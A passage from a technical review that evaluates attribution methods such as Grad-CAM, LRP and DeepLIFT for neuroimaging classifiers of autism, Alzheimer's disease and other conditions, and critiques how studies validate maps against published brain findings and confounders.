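Grad-CAM and removal gave consistent results for the small groups of edges. The edges within the salience network had the highest Grad-CAM values relative to the other edges, by more than half a standard deviation. In scans taken at rest, they were also the only small group whose removal had a significant effect. Among the larger groups, the two methods gave different results for the central executive network, as described earlier.

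The two methods also differed on scans taken during a task. Removing the edges that touch the salience network lowered accuracy on resting scans but had no significant effect on task scans, while the Grad-CAM values were similar for both. Leming and Suckling suggest that a classifier may use some edges to tell resting scans from task scans before it classifies the person's sex. Such edges would affect the classifier's output without directly separating women from men.

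The differences in AUC are small. The 300 classifiers in each condition learned from overlapping samples of the same people, so a statistically significant difference shows that the effect holds across classifiers but does not show that it would appear in another population.

### Retain and retrain

Researchers can also keep the highlighted inputs and remove everything else. Rahman, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting models interpreting brain dynamics*, call this retain and retrain (RAR). They tested it on three disorders:

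| Disorder | Collection | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | ABIDE | 314 | 255 |
| Schizophrenia | FBIRN | 160 | 151 |
| Alzheimer's disease | OASIS | 186 | 186 |

Their recurrent network took the activity of 53 brain components over time as input, instead of a connectivity matrix. The researchers computed maps with *Integrated Gradients* and a smoothed version of it, kept the highest-scoring 5% of input values and set the rest to zero. They then calculated connectivity matrices from the result and trained a support vector machine on them. For all three disorders, this support vector machine did better than one trained on a random 5%.

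The random baseline was probably too easy to beat. A correlation between two components requires values from both at the same moment, and keeping 5% of the values at random keeps both at only 1 in 400 time points. The highlighted values of patients with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease were concentrated in short intervals, so many components kept values at the same moments. Choosing whole intervals at random would have been a fairer comparison. This objection is weaker for autism, where Rahman and colleagues found no such concentration.

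The second classifier may also have partly recovered the network's prediction from the positions of the zeros. The researchers computed each map for the class that the network predicted, including for the people in the test set, so this could happen if maps for "patient" and "control" highlight different components.

Retaining the highlighted inputs is a more lenient test than removing them. A map passes if the highlighted inputs are enough for a good prediction, even if many others would have worked equally well. Hooker and colleagues tried the retention test on photographs and found that all the methods scored within a narrow range, so they considered it a poor way to tell good methods from bad ones.

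### Infidelity and sensitivity

Two other measures avoid retraining by making many changes to the input of the original network. Infidelity measures how well a map predicts the effect of these changes. With φ for the map, f for the class score and I for a random change to the input x, it is the average of

[I · φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

For example, take the model y = 3a − 2b and a map that gives effects per unit of 3 for a and −1 for b. If b falls by 0.1, the score rises by 0.2, but the map predicts a rise of 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. The correct map, with −2 for b, has an infidelity of zero. Scores that describe whole contributions, such as those from DeepLIFT, must be converted into effects per unit of change before infidelity is calculated.

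Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the input changes very slightly, and lower is better. It is only useful together with infidelity, because a map that never changes has a perfect sensitivity of zero.

*Extracting Interpretable Brain Biomarkers from Deep Learning Models Trained on rs-fMRI Data* used both measures to compare attribution methods on METAFormer. DeepLIFT balanced the two measures best. The other methods were Integrated Gradients, two SHAP variants and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time. The comparison again did not include Grad-CAM or LRP. Its result does not seriously conflict with that of Vidya and colleagues, because DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also performed similarly in the ROAR test.

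The study also tried reference inputs between −1 and 1 and found that −1 worked best. But no brain could produce a correlation matrix filled with −1, because if regions A and B have a correlation of −1, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of 1. A reference can therefore score well on infidelity and sensitivity even though comparing an input with it has no medical meaning.

### What to put in place of an edge

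Vidya and colleagues chose zero because a correlation of zero means that two regions are unrelated, which they consider uninformative. But the lack of a relationship is also information about the brain. If an edge averages 0.6 in healthy people with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value of zero is three standard deviations below the healthy average, and a trained network may treat it as a sign of severe disease.

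Setting an edge to zero also has no effect if the edge is already zero, as in the earlier example of a patient with a missing connection. Deleting that decisive edge would leave the score unchanged, so a map that correctly highlighted it would get no credit.

The problem is less serious with retraining, because the new network learns nothing from an edge that has the same value for every person, whether that value is 0 or 0.6. Without retraining, the average across the training group is usually safer than zero. Copying the value from a randomly chosen person also keeps the normal spread of values, although the copied value may not fit the rest of the matrix.

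Any of these edits, even a small one, can produce an impossible correlation matrix. The healthy control in the missing-connection example had correlations of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5. Given the first two values, the third can be at most 0.49, so no real person could have all three.

Setting all of a region's edges to zero always produces a valid correlation matrix, because it describes a region whose activity is uncorrelated with the rest of the brain. The same is true of removing every edge that touches a brain network, as Bhat and colleagues did to measure reliability. However, such matrices are very unusual, and the test cannot show the effect of a single edge. Rahman and colleagues also avoided invalid matrices, by editing the activity time series and recalculating the correlations.

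### Counterfactual connectomes

A counterfactual connectome is an altered version of a person's connectivity matrix that the classifier assigns to the other class. The researcher looks for the smallest realistic change that switches the classifier's output from "patient" to "control", rather than removing an edge and observing the effect. The differences between the two matrices serve as the explanation.

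The patient with the missing A–C connection shows how this works. The model's weights were 1 for A–B, −1 for B–C and −2 for A–C, and the patient's score was 1.0. The smallest change that lowers the score to the control's value of 0, measured as straight-line distance, is:

| Edge | Patient | Counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.60 | 0.43 | −0.17 |
| B–C | −0.40 | −0.23 | +0.17 |
| A–C (missing) | 0 | 0.33 | +0.33 |

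The missing connection changes the most, although the basic LRP rule assigned it no relevance. The new matrix happens to be a possible connectivity matrix, but the calculation does not guarantee this.

*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes a related method that researchers have used on resting-state scans from ABIDE. To explain a prediction, the method looks for pertinent positives, a minimal set of features that is enough for the model to make that prediction, and pertinent negatives, features that must be absent for the model to make it.

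When the input has thousands of edges, the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision may be meaningless. If a linear model gives each of 6,670 edges a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, changing every edge by 0.003 in the right direction would lower the score by 1.0. A change of 0.003 per edge is far smaller than the difference between two scans of the same person, so the counterfactual would reflect a weakness of the classifier rather than a feature of the disease.

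One way to prevent this is to move the patient's correlations step by step towards those of a real control. A weighted average of two correlation matrices is always a valid correlation matrix, so every step is valid if the researcher averages the correlations before applying the Fisher z-transform. Another way is to train a generative network on real matrices and use it to generate the changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with X-rays.

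*GANMEX* used both real and generated examples as reference inputs for attribution methods on images. In its ROAR test, images from a generative network and the closest training images from the other class both gave better results than all-zero references. For connectivity, an advantage of using the closest real control is that its matrix was actually measured. But if that control moved less in the scanner than the patient, the counterfactual may remove the effects of the patient's head motion along with the signs of disease.

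## Agreement with published brain findings

Researchers who publish an attribution map of the brain usually defend it by showing that earlier studies linked the highlighted regions to the same disease, which requires only a literature search. Such agreement measures the map's plausibility, not its faithfulness to how the model made its prediction. It supports the map only if a wrong map would probably have disagreed with the literature, but a wrong map of a connectivity matrix can easily agree.

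### Hippocampal volume in Alzheimer's disease

The comparison works best in structural MRI studies of Alzheimer's disease. The disease shrinks the hippocampus, a structure in the medial temporal lobe that is essential for memory. Software can measure hippocampal volume in each scan, so researchers can compare each person's map with that measurement.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a 3D convolutional network on scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), using a dataset of 969 scans from 193 patients and 151 controls. Its accuracy on 172 test scans was 87.96%. The researchers computed LRP maps of the Alzheimer's score, mainly with the alpha-beta rule at α = 1 and β = 0, and summed the relevance in each brain region. Among correctly classified patients, hippocampal relevance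 correlated with hippocampal volume at −0.560, so smaller hippocampi tended to receive more relevance. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.096, which is not significantly different from zero.

Böhle and colleagues also stress that the LRP maps contained far more relevance in patients than in controls. This is largely because LRP conserves relevance and the Alzheimer's score is low in controls. Conservation could also produce part of the correlation with volume. Patients with more advanced disease probably have both smaller hippocampi and higher scores, and a higher score can raise the relevance of every region.

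In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 663 ADNI scans and tested them on 1,655 people from three other samples. They had predicted high relevance in the medial temporal lobe, particularly the hippocampus. In the German sample of 474 people, hippocampal volume correlated with hippocampal relevance at −0.87 and with whole-brain relevance at −0.62. A general rise in relevance therefore explains some of the result, but hippocampal relevance follows hippocampal volume more closely than whole-brain relevance does.

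Dyrba and colleagues found a higher correlation than Böhle and colleagues partly because their participants' hippocampal volumes varied more. They included healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with dementia, whose average volumes were 6,543, 5,665 and 4,610 mm³, respectively. Böhle and colleagues included only patients, and a narrower range of volumes usually gives a lower correlation.

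Hippocampal volume and relevance may also be correlated partly because of how they were calculated. Dyrba and colleagues calculated both from the same grey-matter images, using the same atlas outline of the hippocampus. LRP multiplies weights by activations, so a map that partly copies its input could follow the volume even in an untrained network. Repeating the calculation with random weights would measure this effect. The effect cannot fully explain the correlation, because the correlation ranged from −0.88 to −0.44 across the ten cross-validation networks, with a median of −0.84. The network with −0.44 may have relied on other regions, or its maps may have been poor.

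Dyrba and colleagues also halved the grey-matter values inside a 30 mm-wide cube in one healthy person's scan, moving the cube across the brain. The predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease rose when the cube covered regions that the average LRP maps highlighted. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the correlation, though it comes from a single scan. The network's accuracy is also consistent with heavy reliance on the hippocampus. Hippocampal volume alone distinguished people with dementia from healthy people with AUCs of 0.917, 0.927 and 0.943 in the three samples, compared with 0.913, 0.950 and 0.953 for the network.

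Agreement with the literature is circular evidence for a method when researchers used that agreement to choose the method's settings. Böhle and colleagues found that the correlation weakened to −0.361 as β rose to 1, and took this as a sign that β values near 0 are more neurobiologically meaningful. But Sixt and colleagues proved that the later layers have little influence on maps with β = 0, so these maps may show where the early layers respond to shrunken tissue rather than how the full network uses that response.

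Agreement is also easier to find when the expected finding is broad. When Böhle and colleagues ranked regions by the ratio of relevance in patients to relevance in controls, the top regions included the hippocampus and amygdala, but also the transverse temporal gyrus and planum temporale, which process sound. All four match if the expected finding is "the temporal lobe". *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that LRP and guided backpropagation studies consistently identified the hippocampi and other temporal structures. Both Alzheimer's entries in its table used scans of 344 people from ADNI, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

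### A meta-analysis as the reference map

A meta-analysis can replace the loose expectation with a fixed map. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) combined 77 studies that had compared local tissue volume between patients and controls, none of which used ADNI data, into a map of where the disease reliably shrinks the brain. They then trained networks on ADNI scans of 250 patients and 252 controls, and averaged the LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM maps over the test scans.

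They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two maps share, divided by the sum of their volumes. It runs from 0 to 1 and is always at least as high as the IoU. The table gives the best scores from a later conference abstract, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), and the IoU calculated from each.

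| Map | Best Dice score | Equivalent IoU |
|---|---|---|
| *Integrated Gradients* | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| LRP | 0.502 | 0.34 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.363 | 0.22 |

These are best-case figures because the researchers tried 850 combinations of smoothing and cutoff for each map and compared every one with the meta-analysis. Somebody studying a disease without a reference map could not choose the settings this way. The figures also need to be compared with the score of an uninformative map. If the reference covered 20% of the grey matter, for example, marking all of the grey matter would give a Dice score of 0.33.

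The gap between LRP and *Integrated Gradients* is small, and Wang and colleagues used only one LRP setting (β = 0.5), so the table doesn't show which method is better. Even a faithful map may score below 1, because a network may need only a few of the regions that shrink.

### Two networks and 132 regions

The agreement is much weaker on connectivity matrices. *Biomarker Investigation using Multiple Brain Measures from MRI through XAI* (Coluzzi, Bordin and colleagues, 2023) applied Grad-CAM to two classifiers of Alzheimer's disease, a convolutional network that took structural MRI scans as input and a graph network that took structural connectivity matrices. The data came from 692 scanning sessions of 543 people in the public OASIS-3 collection. Median cross-validation accuracy was 81.1% for the image network and 74.2% for the graph network.

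Coluzzi and colleagues used the same atlas of 132 regions for both networks. They averaged the Grad-CAM values of all voxels in each region for the image network, and the values of each region's 131 connections for the graph network. They then tested which regions' values differed between patients and controls, and listed the 20 regions with the highest values in patients.

They had also chosen target regions for each network from earlier research. The image network's target was eight medial temporal regions, including both hippocampi, and the graph network's was the 31 regions of the default mode network. The table compares their results with the number of matches expected from regions drawn at random.

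| Comparison | Found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in both networks | 22 | 24.4 |
| In the top 20 of both networks | 3 | 3.0 |
| Image network: medial temporal regions that were significant | 7 of 8 | 4.2 |
| Image network: medial temporal regions in the top 20 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Graph network: default mode regions that were significant | 16 of 31 | 10.8 |
| Graph network: default mode regions in the top 20 | 5 | 4.7 |

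The two networks agreed no more than chance predicts. Of the 132 regions, 70 were significant for the image network and 46 for the graph network, so two unrelated lists of these lengths would share about 24 regions on average (70 × 46 / 132). The networks shared 22, which Coluzzi and colleagues describe as being in agreement.

Because the two maps differ, neither confirms the other. Both could still be faithful, since structural MRI shows lost tissue and the matrices show lost connections.

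The match with the chosen targets is somewhat better. Random selection would produce seven or more significant medial temporal regions about 5% of the time, and 16 or more significant default mode regions about 2% of the time. These probabilities treat each region as independent, but the left and right copies of a structure tend to behave alike, so the real evidence is weaker. Coluzzi and colleagues also report that 12 of 17 default mode structures were significant in at least one hemisphere, but random selection would produce about nine, because each structure has two chances to be counted.

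The results for individual regions fit the literature less well than the totals. In the graph network, the hippocampus, precuneus and posterior cingulate cortex did not differ significantly between patients and controls, although the last two are core parts of the default mode network. In the image network, the hippocampi were significant but did not rank in the top 20.

### Group differences in autism

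Researchers can also compare a map with the group differences in their own data. Leming, Baron-Cohen and Suckling (2020), in *Single-participant structural connectivity matrices lead to greater accuracy in classification of participants*, did this with 29,288 pairs of structural and functional matrices, 1,555 of them from autistic people. Each entry in the structural matrices measured how much the distribution of grey-matter values differed between two regions, not the nerve fibres connecting them. The AUC was 0.730 for the structural matrices and 0.696 for the functional ones.

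Most edges differed significantly between autistic people and controls, but the averaged Grad-CAM maps did not correlate significantly with the sizes of these differences for either kind of matrix. Leming and colleagues conclude that the networks relied very little, if at all, on differences that conventional statistics can detect. That is possible, since a network can use combinations of edges or subtract noise with suppressors. The maps may also have failed to show what the networks used.

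Leming and colleagues found published support for their maps. The structural maps centred on the left and right Heschl's gyri, which process sound, and on the upper vermis of the cerebellum. Earlier studies had reported unusual development of Heschl's gyrus and the cerebellum in autism. The functional maps had no clear centres, and the researchers suggest this may be further evidence for reviews that describe autism as a difference across whole networks. A third set of maps, from regional grey-matter volumes in the same scans, highlighted mostly different regions, and the researchers noted some similarities between these and the findings of a meta-analysis. They found some published support for all three different results, which suggests they would have found some for a wrong map too.

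### Imagined hand movements

Researchers can make more specific predictions in studies of healthy brain function. Borra and Magosso (2025), in *A deep learning-enriched framework for analyzing brain functional connectivity*, used EEG recordings of 63 people who imagined moving their right or left hand. They measured directed connectivity with Granger causality, which tests whether past activity at one site helps predict later activity at another. Earlier studies had found that imagining right-hand movement strengthens connections from left to right regions, and that imagining left-hand movement does the opposite.

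Borra and Magosso trained a convolutional network to distinguish the two motor imagery tasks and used DeepLIFT to find the frequencies and the incoming and outgoing connections behind its decisions. According to their abstract, the results match the known markers of motor imagery. The expected pattern reverses between the left and right hands, so a map that only copied the strongest connections of both tasks would not show this reversal.

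The test is still fairly easy to pass. A network can separate right from left only by using signals that differ between them, so any method that follows the network's output at all should highlight some of these signals. The maps also score the total flow into or out of a site, so they do not show whether DeepLIFT can find a single edge. A comparison of patients with controls has no such reversal.

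### How often a random map agrees

Suppose a map highlights 12 of the 116 regions in the AAL atlas, and the literature links 40 regions to the disease. A random choice of 12 regions would include about 4.1 of the published ones on average (12 × 40 / 116). The table shows how often a random map would include at least as many published regions as a given result.

| Matches among the 12 regions | Probability with a random map |
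|---|---|
| 1 or more | 99.5% |
| 4 or more | 65% |
| 6 or more | 19% |
| 7 or more | 7% |
| 8 or more | 2% |

A paper that discusses four or five previously reported regions out of 12 has therefore shown almost nothing. Even eight matches may not be enough. If the map and the literature both treat the two hemispheres alike, the researcher has in effect drawn 6 left-right pairs out of 58, of which 20 are in the literature. The probability of matching at least four pairs (eight regions) by chance is then about 10%.

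Edges are even easier to match if the published findings list only regions. Each edge joins two regions, so 57% of all edges touch at least one of the 40 regions. A researcher who counts an edge as a match when either end is among the 40 would expect to match 11 or 12 of 20 edges chosen at random.

Choosing the literature after seeing the map makes chance agreement more likely. If a random map has a 7% chance of seven matches with one published list, it has about a 30% chance of seven matches with at least one of five unrelated lists. Autism research offers many findings to choose from. Vidya and colleagues emphasized the visual cortex in their ABIDE study, while the preprint that simulated an imbalance between excitation and inhibition emphasized two default mode regions in the same collection, and both cite published support. Both maps may be faithful, but if either were wrong, the group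 that produced it could not have learned this from the literature.

### Motion, scanners and preprocessing

A classifier that relies on a confounder can also produce a map that matches published findings. Head motion typically weakens the measured correlation between distant brain regions. Coluzzi and colleagues cite functional studies that found weaker connections between the front and back of the default mode network in Alzheimer's disease. A classifier that identifies patients by their head motion could use these same connections, and a faithful map would then highlight what looks like a sign of the disease. The published finding may itself be partly due to motion, in which case the map would agree with it because both reflect the same error.

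Leming and colleagues reduced this risk by matching the distributions of head motion, age, brain size and data collection across both groups. This meant discarding many scans, and few studies of single disorders have enough to do that. Matching on a few variables can also leave the groups different in other ways. Wang and colleagues compared groups with similar ages and a similar mix of scanner field strengths, but 34 patients came from a later phase of ADNI that contributed no controls, so a network could have learned to recognise that phase.

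Coluzzi and colleagues report 557 control sessions and 135 patient sessions, and also 557 scans from one type of scanner and 135 from another. The identical numbers could mean that controls were scanned on one type and patients on the other, or they may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the scanner did reveal the diagnosis perfectly, the image network would probably have done better than 81.1%. A table of diagnoses by scanner would settle the question, but the maps' agreement with the literature cannot.

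Preprocessing can create a shortcut even when the groups are well matched. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied skull-stripping, the common step of removing everything outside the brain from an MRI scan. They used 990 scans of patients and 990 of controls from ADNI, matched for age and sex. Their networks averaged 71.1% accuracy on whole-head scans and 81.6% on skull-stripped ones. Converting the skull-stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes most of the contrast between grey and white matter, left accuracy between 78.1% and 81.6%. The researchers conclude from these results and from LRP maps that the networks relied heavily on the brain outline that skull-stripping creates.

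The outline carries some real anatomical information, because a brain changes shape as it shrinks. Whole-head scans also reached 78.0% after conversion to black and white at the highest cutoff, so the network can get a useful shape without skull-stripping. But a map that highlights the edge of a shrunken temporal lobe would match the literature whether the network had responded to the lost tissue or to the border drawn by the skull-stripping software. Tinauer and colleagues could see the outline in their heatmaps, but a heatmap of a connectivity matrix would not show it.

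### A stronger comparison

Agreement with the literature would be much more informative if researchers named the expected findings before computing the map, drew them from studies of people outside their own dataset, and compared the match with chance.

Dyrba and colleagues come closest, since they named the region in advance, tested the networks on separate samples and compared the hippocampus with the whole brain. For a connectivity matrix, the prediction should specify particular edges and whether the disease strengthens or weakens them. "The default mode network" is too broad, as it covered 31 of 132 regions in the study by Coluzzi and colleagues.

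The chance baseline should preserve the structure of the map, so a researcher can shuffle the region names several thousand times, keeping left and right pairs together, and count the matches each time. Maps from a network with random weights show how much of the agreement comes from the data alone. Published lists for other disorders are also a useful control. If an autism map matches the schizophrenia findings equally well, the agreement is little evidence that the map shows anything specific to autism.

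Autism findings that are independent of ABIDE are difficult to find, because so many researchers have used the dataset. If the published finding and the new map both come from ABIDE, they share participants, scanners and head motion. The expected edges should come from other cohorts, and the map should come from a site that did not contribute to training.

To test whether head motion could explain the agreement, a researcher can train a second network to predict head motion in healthy people and compute its map with the same method. If that map matches the published disease findings as well as the disease classifier's map does, the classifier's agreement with those findings is not evidence that it detects the disease.

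Agreement with published findings would not validate a new biomarker. Suppose a map highlights ten edges that the researchers predicted and two that nobody has reported. The ten matches make the other two more credible only if the method is equally reliable for both kinds of edge. The known edges may be easier to detect because they differ strongly and consistently between groups, while the new ones could be suppressors or artifacts of head motion. To check the new edges, the researchers have to change them in the input and look for the same group difference in new people.
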